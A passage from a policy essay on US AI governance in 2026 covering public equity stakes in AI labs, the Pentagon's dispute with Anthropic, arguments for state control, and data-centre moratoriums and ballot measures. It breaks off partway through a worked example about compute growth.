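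By then, Altman had been pitching a government stake in AI companies to Trump's officials for more than a year. In April OpenAI published a proposal for a "Public Wealth Fund". Fortune (2026) reported that after Sanders announced his plan at the start of June, Altman spoke to him about how their ideas overlapped. They disagreed on the size of the stake. In Newsday, Sanders described the attitude of people like Altman and Trump as "maybe we'll buy off the public" with 5% of the profits. Axios' *Trump* (2026) reported that people in the industry were discussing stakes of 1–5%.

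Trump told reporters on 5 June that the public could become "a partner with the companies". His reasoning was partly about AI's popularity, as he said people were "going to like it better" if they benefited from it. Sacks, though he feared state control, also showed some sympathy that day. He blamed AI executives for frightening the public about mass unemployment without explaining the benefits, and said he could "almost support the Sanders proposal as a stupidity tax".

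The voluntary version also has legal problems. Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026) reported that the administration would probably need Congress to authorise it to hold shares in private companies. Bearer-Friend and Polcz call the voluntary approach a form of corruption, in which AI companies would bribe Trump to hold off regulation. They expect private deals that would give the public some income but no votes, and that a later administration could undo. They offer no evidence that anyone has agreed to such a trade, but a company that needs the government's goodwill has an obvious reason to offer it shares. A law that applied to every company would leave less room for bargaining.

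The agreement between Trump and Sanders is therefore narrow. Both like the idea of Americans receiving money from AI companies, but only Sanders wants to force the companies to share control. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) called the bill unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, Sanders will have to reintroduce it, and Trump could still veto it.

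### What the polls measured

The most quoted figure comes from Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), in which 69% of Americans supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund. Support was 82% among Democrats, 77% among independents and 59% among Republicans.

For its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), Verasight asked 1,690 adults on 18 and 19 June about a proposed law requiring AI companies "to transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public". It randomly divided them into two groups, telling one that "a Senator" had proposed the law and the other that Bernie Sanders had. The wording was otherwise identical. Respondents could strongly support, somewhat support, somewhat oppose or strongly oppose the proposal.

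Verasight ran a small version of the party-cue experiment that is otherwise missing from research on AI policy. Overall support was 69% without Sanders's name and 64% with it, a difference that could be chance. Among Republicans, support fell from 59% to 48%. Verasight doesn't say how many Republicans were in each group, but if there were about 325, the true drop could be between about 2 and 20 points. Sanders's name probably reduced Republican support for the proposal, though almost half still backed it. The party cue was fairly weak, because respondents weren't told that Republican leaders opposed the plan, and Trump had spoken warmly about public stakes only two weeks before.

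Most of the 69% support was also lukewarm. In the group that didn't see Sanders's name, 21% strongly supported the proposal and 48% somewhat supported it. The question didn't mention that the owners would get no compensation or that the fund would vote on how to run the companies. It also had no "not sure" option, which 35% of people chose when it was offered on another question in the survey, about who should have the final say in safety disputes. Many people who "somewhat" supported the stock transfer had probably never thought about it before.

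Direct safety rules were more popular in the same survey. Verasight found that 81% of respondents, and 80% of Republicans, would let the federal government block the release of a risky AI system. That question had four answers and, like the one on ownership, no "not sure" option, so the comparison is reasonably fair. Someone whose main aim is safety and who wants Republican votes would find public ownership harder to sell than direct safety rules.

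### Would a stake make the labs safer?

Sanders presents the bill partly as a way to control the technology. His office said in a press release that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down". Whether a public stake would let them do that depends on what rights come with the shares.

| Arrangement | Public's share of the profits | Public's say over a lab |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | Half | Half the votes, and seats on the board |
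| Voluntary stake | Perhaps 1–5% | Probably none |
| Golden share | None needed | A veto over certain decisions |
| Mandatory testing | None | A legal duty on the lab to test its models |

A small stake without votes would give the public no way to influence what a lab does. Even shareholders with votes don't normally decide when a model is ready for release. Managers do, and they answer to the board. The Sanders bill could therefore affect safety mainly through the directors the commission appoints. These directors could ask about models the lab uses only internally, and they could argue for a delay without breaching a duty to maximise profit.

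But public safety is only one of the five goals they would have to promote, and the bill doesn't rank these goals for cases where they conflict. For example, a delay that protects the public might threaten a lab's solvency, or reduce competition by letting a rival get far ahead.

Owning half of every lab could also help the labs slow down together. Labs say they can't slow down alone because their rivals would overtake them. A fund with an equal stake in all of them has little financial reason to care which American lab wins, so it could ask them all to slow down at once. But the bill seems to rule this out, because it forbids the commission to use its votes in competing companies in any way that "has the effect of coordinating" their competitive conduct. The clause is meant to prevent the fund from running a cartel, but it could easily cover a joint pause on training new models. Sanders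 could fix this by adding an exception for safety.

The government can also intervene in AI companies without owning shares in them. Bearer-Friend and Polcz mention that orders from the executive branch had recently forced Anthropic to take its Fable model offline. They use this to show how unpredictable informal government pressure is.

Avi-Yonah thinks control is the main reason to want a stake, and would give the government a golden share, which carries powers out of proportion to its value. The US government has one in US Steel, and Britain has used them in privatised utilities. A golden share could let the government veto the release of a dangerous model without giving the public any of the profits, or any reason to worry about losing them. How much control the state should have over the labs is a separate question from who should receive their profits. Schneier on Security's *Bernie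 Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) agrees with Sanders that concentrated power is the most urgent risk from AI, but prefers a different remedy.

### Would people who profit from AI want it slowed?

Bearer-Friend and Polcz see it as an advantage that the tax would align the Treasury with investors who want to preserve the value of their shares. This is a problem for safety, because a government deciding whether to halt a profitable model would also be deciding whether to reduce its own income. Avi-Yonah reports that two former officials who had run the Biden administration's chip subsidies raised the same objection to the Intel deal, asking whether policymakers would act "as national stewards or as corporate shareholders".

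Voters would face the same conflict. If a pause in AI development lowered the companies' value by a fifth, each person's payment would fall by about $200 a year on Sanders's estimate, or $800 for a family of four. Most people would accept that to avoid a disaster they believed in, but they would be more certain of the loss than of the disaster, and opponents of the pause would mention the $800. Support for a pause was already lower when pollsters reminded people of AI's benefits. If Congress had spent the money on healthcare instead, a fall in the fund's value would force it to cut services or find the money elsewhere.

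The effect may not be large. A payment of $1,000 is small compared with a lost salary, and someone who fears for their job may still want AI to slow down. Recklessness could also hurt long-term owners, since a serious accident could destroy a company's value. There seems to be no direct evidence on how AI dividends would change people's opinions, though Trump evidently expects them to make AI more popular.

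The fund could reduce the conflict by gradually selling its AI shares and buying shares in thousands of other companies, as the funds in Norway and Alaska do with their oil money. People's payments would then depend much less on how fast AI develops, but the public would also lose votes in the labs as the fund sold its shares.

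## Should the state take control of AI labs?

A government can control an AI lab without owning any of it. In 2026 the US government took leading models offline, threatened to force a lab to work on the government's terms, and shut that lab out of military contracts. Some people on the left, and some in national security, think the government should go much further.

### Four kinds of control

Nationalisation can mean that the state takes ownership of a company, or only that it takes over running it. The US government took over running the railways in 1917, paid the shareholders for the use of their property, and gave the railways back in 1920. Either form of nationalisation would be a full takeover of a lab, and there are three milder options.

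| Form of control | What the state would do | Legal power it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Full takeover | Own a lab, or run it on the owners' behalf | An act of Congress, and compensation for the owners |
| Government-led project | Set the goals, pay the costs and control access, while companies do the work | Money from Congress; existing contracting law covers companies that agree |
| Emergency orders | Tell a private lab to do or stop something specific | A law that already gives the president that power |
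| Public lab | Build its own models in competition with private labs | Money from Congress, and probably a law to set the lab up |

A president can't seize a lab without authorization from Congress. During the Korean War Harry Truman ordered the government to take over the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and in 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that he lacked the power to do so because Congress had not given it to him.

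Emergency orders are quicker because the laws already exist. The best known is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president make companies accept contracts needed for national defence and fulfil them before others. The Biden administration also used it to make AI developers report safety test results (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act* that the law has become a general-purpose tool for presidents of both parties to intervene in the economy, under an ever wider definition of national defence.

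Even so, the Act doesn't allow a president to confiscate a company. The original version allowed the president to requisition property in return for payment, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. It is also unclear whether the Act allows a president to order a company to change a product as well as supply it, which matters if the product is a model trained to refuse certain tasks.

A state could set up a public lab without taking control of private ones. In 2025, Switzerland's public universities released their own language model, Apertus, though it was much smaller than the leading commercial models. A public lab at the frontier would need data centres as large as those of its private rivals. It would give the government its own experts, and its own models to study, but it would not slow the private labs and might become another competitor in the race.

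### The national-security case

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher, made the best-known case for a government-led project in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He thought AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 and would then improve itself very quickly, so a country with a lead of even a year or two might gain a decisive military advantage. He argued that no government would leave something so powerful to a start-up, and that the labs' security was far too weak to stop Chinese spies from stealing their model weights. He expected the United States to start a project by 2027 or 2028, probably with the labs as contractors, much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin work for the Pentagon. He thought a secure lead would then give the country time to slow down and make the technology safe.

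These arguments support different amounts of control. The risk of theft is a reason to guard the weights, which the state could do without running the lab. Military importance is a better reason for a government-led project. The argument about safety only works if the government would give up some of its lead to be more careful, which Aschenbrenner hoped for but could not promise.

In November 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended developing AI as capable as humans through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Trump made the same comparison when he launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025, but that was a plan to use AI for scientific research with private companies as partners, and it did not take over any AI labs.

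In practice, the US government has extended its control over AI labs piecemeal. In June 2026 it caused two of the most capable American models to be taken offline worldwide for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). By October the administration had a framework for new models that *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called a de facto licensing system. The government had not published it, so outsiders did not know which models it covered. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official and member of Trump's AI task force, has threatened to use export controls and other executive powers against labs that don't cooperate, The Information reported in *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*.

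Security specialists still want more from Washington. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that it should treat the labs' security as a national responsibility rather than a private business decision. This is the most persuasive part of Aschenbrenner's case, and it doesn't require a takeover. But his wider argument can work against anyone who wants AI to slow down. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) points out that once a government treats technological leadership as a matter of national security, it can oppose any slowdown as strategically dangerous.

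### What happened between the Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which produced two long court rulings, is the clearest example of the state pressuring a lab. The facts below come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which describes most of them as undisputed.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on military use of Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also thought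 existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Or it might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

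Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some of them up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next day Michael, who had written the memorandum justifying it, emailed Amodei about the contract they were still negotiating and said "we are very close here".

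Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. The California court ruled for the company on 27 August. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the government in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| Point | California court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Whose sabotage the law covers | That of "an adversary" | That of "any person" |
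| Could Anthropic disrupt military work? | It can't access, alter or shut down a model once the military has it | It trains restrictions into Claude, and these had already blocked some government tasks |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential |
| Result | The designation and both public orders were illegal | The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its supply chain |

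The difference comes partly from the wording of the laws and partly from how the courts read the same events. The D.C. Circuit gave weight to a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude in a military operation abroad, which it said left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would work when needed. In the California court's account, an Anthropic executive had made a comment to a software supplier, the company did nothing to stop the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that he had no objection.

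The Pentagon's best argument is that elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide how a country fights. This is a good reason to buy from someone else, and even the California court agreed that the Pentagon could choose its supplier. But it does not justify making a company that supplies parts to the army stop using Claude in its accounts department. That wider ban, and Trump's description of Anthropic as a "radical left, woke company", are much easier to explain as punishment.

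The case was still open in November. Michael had said after the California ruling that Anthropic was still a designated supply chain risk (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. Anthropic argues that companies could face punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands if the ruling stands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The technology trade group CCIA also objects that the decision widens what counts as a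 supply chain risk (*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026).

The most important fact for the question of state control may be that the government used its power to try to remove two safeguards, not to add any. Anthropic could refuse because it was a private company with other customers, and it could go to court. A lab under Pentagon control could not have done either. But Anthropic's refusal did not keep AI out of the Pentagon. OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of the ban.

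### The left's case for taking control

Spencer Ackerman, a left-wing national security journalist, argues for a full state takeover. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few oligarchs. People outside the labs can't tell whether the companies are building an "extinction machine" or committing fraud to inflate a bubble. Ackerman thinks the public has no reason to trust the people in charge in either case.

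Ackerman is especially scornful of a draft bill, backed by Anthropic, that would let regulators block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing $1 billion of damage. He is wrong to present this threshold for blocking a release as permission to kill 50 people, but he has a point that a private company was proposing how much danger the public should accept.

Many readers took the column as a call to bail out the AI companies. In a follow-up, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) explained that the owners should get nothing. One reader had pointed out that France paid industry huge sums for the companies it nationalised in the 1980s. Ackerman sees the matter as one of sovereignty, meaning that the people should rule rather than the oligarchs, and he wants the left to get used to talking about taking industries from their owners.

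Ackerman's case is more radical than the case for a public wealth fund, and in one way more consistent, because an annual payment to each citizen wouldn't address the problem if AI could end democracy or kill everyone. His case also doesn't depend on whether AI is a real danger or a bubble, since he thinks the owners are unfit either way.

Ackerman's choice of method is much weaker. He proposes using the Defense Production Act, but that law does not authorise uncompensated confiscation, and the Constitution forbids it. The Act also gives its powers to the president, who will be Trump until January 2029. Ackerman complains that AI companies are embedding themselves in the "Security State", but an emergency takeover would probably give the same officials control of the labs. Public control in his sense would need a law specifying who runs the labs, who can remove those people, and what they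 may not do with the models.

### Would state control make AI safer?

AI labs avoid slowing down mainly because they fear being overtaken. A government that controlled all the American labs could stop them fearing one another by pausing them together, but taking over just one would only help the others. The government would still face competition from abroad, and it may feel that pressure more strongly than a company does.

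A state takeover of the labs could make the international race worse. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that China would see an American Manhattan Project for AI as a bid for domination, and might respond with sabotage or cyberattacks. A private company's model can also alarm a foreign government, but a secret military project is harder to present as commercial.

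The security argument for state control is stronger. Governments can vet staff, isolate computers and watch for foreign spies in ways that companies can't easily match. But government control of the Manhattan Project didn't stop Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, from giving the Soviet Union details of the bomb's design. Private labs can also get some government protection. The California court noted that before the dispute, Anthropic had received a Top Secret clearance for its facilities after 18 months of vetting.

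State control could make AI development more accountable or less. Voters can remove a president but not the head of a lab, and Congress can demand documents from a government agency. But a national-security project would be secret, and judges are cautious about interfering in national security. In April the D.C. Circuit refused Anthropic's request to suspend its exclusion, partly because the judges did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict", the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports. Citizens would probably find it even harder to challenge a project the government ran itself.

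The most serious danger is that one administration would control every leading model. If the labs stayed private, a president who wanted to use AI to monitor political opponents would have to find one that agreed, and its staff might resign or talk to the press. In a single state project, officials could give the order to their own employees. Civil servants and soldiers sometimes refuse illegal orders too, but a government with AI might need fewer people to cooperate.

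Free-market writers oppose state control of AI labs. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that major technological revolutions eventually bring calls for political control or government ownership. This is a reason to be sceptical of such calls, but it doesn't show that AI is no more dangerous than earlier technologies. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ball takes the dangers more seriously. He doubts that anyone should have absolute control over AI, and he thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly. He proposes instead that the government authorise several private bodies to certify labs. Certification would be voluntary, and certified labs would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models.

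Ball's plan avoids concentrating power in the state, but a reckless lab could choose not to take part. The plan also does nothing to stop labs racing each other, and stopping that race is the strongest safety reason for state control.

### The lesson of the Atomic Energy Commission

The United States has already tried giving one agency the job of both promoting a dangerous technology and making it safe. In 1946 Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian agency, to take over the Manhattan Project's laboratories and factories. The government owned all the fissile material, and no private company could own a reactor. A 1954 law let companies build and own nuclear power stations under licence. It required the AEC to encourage this industry and to protect the public from its dangers.

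The two jobs conflicted because strict safety rules made reactors slower and more expensive to build. In the mid-1960s the AEC updated an earlier study of how bad a reactor accident could be. The results looked worse because reactors had become larger, and the AEC did not publish them until 1973. There was also a dispute about the emergency system that floods a reactor with water if it loses its normal coolant. In small-scale tests in Idaho around 1970, most of the water never reached the model core. At public hearings that began in 1972, scientists from the AEC's own laboratories, whose research it funded, testified that they had doubts about the system.

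In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and inspecting civilian reactors, and another agency, later absorbed into the Department of Energy, took over research and promotion. The motive was partly safety and partly the oil crisis, which had made politicians want an agency that would concentrate on energy supply.

The split helped but did not solve everything. After the accident at the Three Mile Island power station in 1979, a presidential commission found that the new regulator still sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. Oversight was worse at the nuclear weapons plants, which Congress had left outside the new regulator's authority. The department that made the weapons also supervised its own safety, mostly in secret. Several plants caused severe contamination, and in 1989 federal agents raided one of them, Rocky Flats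 in Colorado, over environmental crimes.

The weapons plants are the better comparison for a government takeover of AI labs, because the state owned them, contractors ran them and secrecy protected them from criticism. The civilian reactors are closer to the situation in 2026, when labs are private and the government both promotes and restrains them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, is part of the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is to help American business. The Pentagon is an important customer, and the White House wants to beat China but can also hold up a model's release. An official who found a serious fault in a model could therefore create a problem for their own employer, even though the state owns none of the labs.

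Other parts of the comparison don't carry over. The AEC started with a government monopoly and let companies in, while a takeover of AI would take an existing industry from its owners. Inspectors can count and weigh uranium, but anyone who steals a model's weights can copy them. A reactor keeps roughly the same design for decades, but Ball points out that labs change their models almost weekly and researchers don't fully understand how the models work. An AI regulator would therefore need to follow a lab's work continuously, whereas the AEC could examine a design before anyone built it.

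Separating the roles of owner and inspector would be more urgent after a takeover, because the lab's owner would then have soldiers, secrecy laws and prosecutors at its disposal. The inspectors would need their own experts and budget, clearance to see classified work, and a way to report to Congress without the lab's permission. Congress could set up this inspectorate while the labs are still private, which would be much easier than doing so after a president had taken control of them.

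## Should new data centres be stopped?

A town council can reject a data centre, whereas taking over an AI lab would need an act of Congress. The most capable models depend on enormous data centres, so some people who want AI to slow down would like to stop construction. Many of their allies have no particular view on AI models but don't want to live next to a data centre or help pay for its electricity.

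A data-centre moratorium is a temporary legal halt to approving, building or expanding data centres. By late 2026, politicians in both parties were calling for one, but they disagreed about what should end it.

### What the bills would do

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the broadest proposal in March 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would halt all building and upgrading of AI data centres from the day it became law, including work already under way, but finished centres could keep running. In June, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version, which her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) describes as a temporary prohibition.

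The Senate bill covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", which it doesn't define. It also covers any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either the densely powered server racks or the liquid cooling that AI chips tend to need. Twenty megawatts is about a fiftieth of the capacity of New Carlisle, the largest site on Epoch AI's list. The bill doesn't define an upgrade either. Because its definition of a data centre includes the server racks, replacing old chips with new ones might count as an illegal upgrade, though a company's lawyers would argue that it doesn't.

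The halt has no end date. It would last until Congress had passed one or more laws to ensure that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before their release, to check among other things that they don't threaten "the future of humanity";
- workers share in the economic gains, through policies to prevent job losses and to spread the companies' wealth;
- any later data centre creates union jobs, takes no subsidies, doesn't raise consumers' bills or harm the environment, and needs the consent of the communities it affects.

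One of these laws would also have to end the moratorium explicitly. Congress would therefore decide for itself whether it had met the conditions, and a later Congress could repeal the moratorium altogether. The condition about dangerous models applies to products before release, so a lab could avoid it by keeping its strongest model for internal use. Enforcement also looks weak. The energy secretary could inspect sites, issue subpoenas and hold up future permits, but the bill sets no fine for building during the moratorium.

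Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican, called for a national moratorium in November, in a post on X listing five things Senate Republicans should do before they lost their majority. The others included defunding Planned Parenthood and suspending the gas tax. VoteWiser's *Josh Hawley*, which reposts a Washington Examiner article, describes him as the first Republican senator to back the idea. A spokesperson said the halt should last until Congress passes a bill of rights on electricity prices, "giving taxpayers guarantees of no rate increases". Sanders's moratorium would instead last until Congress passes laws about AI.

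Hawley had already written a bill on data centres' electricity supply with Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut. The U.S. Senate's *Guaranteeing Rate Insulation from Data Centers Act* (2026), or GRID Act, would require data centres of 20 megawatts or more to get all their power, including back-up power, from sources separate from the public grid, but it isn't a moratorium. The requirement would start 180 days after the bill became law, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day. Existing sites could stay on the grid for up to ten years if the energy secretary certified each year that they weren't raising other people's rates. If a site did raise them, its owner could still get the certificate by paying credits to make up the difference.

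| Proposal | What it would stop | What would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's bill | Building and upgrading AI data centres | New laws on AI products, workers and communities |
| Hawley's call | New data centres | A law guaranteeing no rise in electricity rates |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's GRID Act | Large data centres using the public grid | Data centres with their own power supply |

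Axios' *Senate data-center costs bill ignites debate over consequences* (2026) reported that the GRID Act started an argument among AI and energy interests. A big new customer can lower other people's bills as well as raise them, because the grid has large fixed costs and a data centre that pays its full share leaves less for everyone else to pay. Under the Act, existing sites could use the certificates to show that they do no harm, but a new site would have to stay off the grid even if joining it would have made its neighbours' electricity cheaper.

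Congress came closest to agreement on a milder idea, that data centres should cover their own energy costs. By September the House had overwhelmingly passed a bill that would make state regulators consider requiring this (News From The States, *Trump likes data centers. Congress seems stuck*, 2026). In the Senate, the Ohio Republican Jon Husted proposed a Ratepayer Protection Act to make technology companies pay for the power plants and infrastructure their data centres need. Trump said he would have signed it. But Democrats blocked it on 30 September, five weeks before the election (Sivak and Merino, *Dems deny GOP a midterm win by blocking Husted data center bill*, 2026). Husted then lost his seat to Sherrod Brown, a Democrat who had called him "the face of data centers".

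### What the neighbours object to

People who live near a proposed data centre mostly complain about things unrelated to what the AI can do. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) lists higher utility bills, damage to land, pollution, noise and a lack of openness about local leaders' deals with developers. Residents also worry about water, which many sites use for cooling.

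Electricity is the most widely felt complaint, since even people who live far from a data centre can end up paying for it. A utility that has to build power lines for a new site may spread the cost over all its customers. A large site can also raise the wholesale price of power in the surrounding region, especially if it draws heavily at times of peak demand. The GRID Act would have the energy secretary study each of these effects before certifying an existing site. Senator Josh Hawley's office expected data centres' demand for power to double within four years when it announced the bill in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bill to Prevent Data Centers from Increasing Electricity Costs* (2026).

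Secrecy makes the other complaints worse. Residents often learn about a project only after officials have signed confidentiality agreements with the developer, which makes it hard to find out how much water or power the site will use. The GRID Act would require companies to publish estimates of both, along with their land purchases, subsidies and agreements with utilities. Senator Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, met residents near a proposed OpenAI site in August and then called for a statewide moratorium. He would exempt projects that don't raise bills, pollute, or rely on confidentiality agreements or sweetheart deals.

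The industry replies that data centres bring investment, jobs and property tax. When voters in Monterey Park, California, banned them in June 2026, the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, said the vote signalled to investors that the area was "closed for business", according to Governing.

These complaints are reasonable but a poor guide to which data centres matter for AI safety. A lab could train a dangerous model at a desert site that has its own power plant, needs very little water and has no neighbours, although such a site would satisfy nearly all of the complaints. A data centre that only streams films doesn't add to the risk from AI, even if its noise keeps the neighbours awake.

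The moratorium's supporters often rely on the local complaints. Senator Bernie Sanders's office presented the bill in March as a pause in AI development "to ensure the safety of humanity" (*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). But Food & Water Watch, an environmental group, hosted the House Democrats' press conference for it on 17 November. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) quotes Representative Chellie Pingree of Maine on energy prices, the grid, and dirty air and water. Jim McGovern of Massachusetts did accuse the White House of being "asleep at the switch when it comes to AI", but didn't mention any particular danger.

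### What the polls found

Americans turned against data centres quickly in 2026. *More Americans now say data centers are negative for the environment* (Kennedy, 2026) reports the change between two Pew Research Center surveys on the centres' effects, one in January and one of 10,548 adults between 20 July and 9 August.

| Share who say data centres are mostly bad for | January 2026 | August 2026 |
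|---|---|---|
| The environment | 39% | 54% |
| Home energy costs | 38% | 50% |
| Quality of life nearby | 30% | 49% |
| Local jobs | 15% | 24% |
| Local tax revenue | 12% | 21% |

Only 4% thought data centres had mostly good effects on the environment, energy costs or quality of life. A majority would be uncomfortable with a new data centre in their area, though many people were still unfamiliar with data centres or unsure about them. Views were most favourable on jobs and taxes, which most people didn't think data centres harmed.

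It's less clear whether the parties were moving apart. Politico's polling in July found opposition growing and becoming more partisan, while AP-NORC found Republicans and Democrats close together in September. Both findings can be right, because a gap can widen and still be small. For example, if opposition rose from 42% to 56% among Democrats and from 40% to 48% among Republicans, the gap would grow, but only from 2 points to 8.

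How pollsters group respondents could also contribute to the gap. Politico's September results on AI left out non-voters, who tend to have weaker party loyalties. If the July results did too, the gap would look wider than in a poll of all adults. The wording matters as well, because a question about a nearby site is mostly about noise and bills, while a question about data centres in general, or about a national ban, is also about growth, China and Trump.

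Republican voters were also getting contradictory messages from their leaders. Trump promoted data centres all year. But in September Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, announced a moratorium on approving them, and Mike Rogers, the party's Senate candidate in Michigan, backed one during his losing campaign. Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas said he would "certainly support" local moratoriums because people in his state were "on fire".

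Polls on particular policies are harder to compare. A UMass Amherst poll found that only 11% of Americans would support an AI data centre in their community, but some of the other 89% may have had no opinion. In October, a Bowling Green State University poll found that 71% of respondents in Ohio favoured a temporary ban on new data-centre construction. This is better evidence of support for a moratorium, but only in Ohio, where more projects were already in dispute than in most states.

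Data centres and AI seemed to have become important to voters by November, when 56% called them a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress in an NBC exit poll (Whalen, 2026, *Voters across the country reject data centers*). Earlier in the year, only 3% of voters had named AI as one of the two biggest issues facing the country. Attention had grown since then, but the questions also differed, since someone can call ten issues a major factor and still name only two as the biggest. The exit poll also asked about AI and data centres together, so we can't tell which of them people had in mind.

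### The ballot measures of November 2026

On 3 November, 41 local measures on data centres were on the ballot, and 40 of them went against the industry. The first reports gave a lower number only because officials were still counting votes when Whalen reported on election night that 33 restrictions had passed or were leading.

The count of ten states appears in Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026), in the CNBC report quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), and in an analysis by the elections website Ballotpedia, summarised in Williams's *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures* (2026). Ohio had 21 measures and Illinois had seven. Between them, Trapnell and Williams also describe measures in California, Florida, Maine, Nevada, New Jersey, North Dakota and Wisconsin, which leaves one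 state unnamed.

Votes "against the industry" took several forms. A "no" was sometimes the restrictive answer, so Redbud Consulting's tracking site *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) sorted every measure by whether its result would restrict or allow data centres. According to Ballotpedia, voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers.

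The approved measures included five full bans, 12 partial ones and three six-month moratoriums in Maine. Alhambra, California, passed its ban with about 82% of the vote and Edgewater, Florida, with about 77%. The reports differ on Ohio, where Trapnell lists five towns with outright bans and Ballotpedia counts three, perhaps because they classify partial bans differently. Some towns chose conditions instead. In Ohio, Grove City will require a public vote on certain large developments, such as those covering more than 50 acres or using 500,000 gallons of water a day, and Perry will require financial guarantees from certain developers seeking tax incentives.

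The one success for developers was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects, including data centres.

Measures like these tend to appear where a developer has proposed something and residents have organised against it, so the 40-to-1 result doesn't mean that nearly every American town would vote the same way. The votes weren't all independent, either, since four of the 13 defeats were rezoning proposals in one town, Wilmington, Ohio. Some measures were only advisory. Still, the industry lost in Republican and Democratic places alike, including on questions that asked voters to approve its projects. Nick Owens, an attorney for the campaign group Conserve Ohio, described people "putting partisan differences aside".

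These votes will probably have little effect on AI itself. A company that can't build in one Ohio town can look in the next county, or in Texas. Local bans would reduce total compute only if they spread so widely that suitable land with enough power became scarce.

### Do fewer buildings mean slower AI?

A national moratorium would prevent companies from avoiding a local ban by moving to the next county. Supporters can also make a good safety case for it. A halt would bind all American labs at once, so none would have to slow down alone. It would also be much easier to check than a rule about software, since nobody outside a lab can see a training run.

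The safety argument for stopping new data centres has four steps, each of which could fail. Building fewer of them would leave labs with less compute than they would otherwise have had. Less compute would slow the improvement of their models. Slower improvement would give researchers and governments more time, and they would use that time to make AI safer.

A simple example shows how much depends on the second step. Imagine a halt that lasts 28 months, with these assumptions:

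- Without the halt, the compute for a lab's largest training runs would double every seven months, as the computing capacity of the largest site has since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.
- Better training methods halve the compute needed for a given result every 14 months, with or without the halt.
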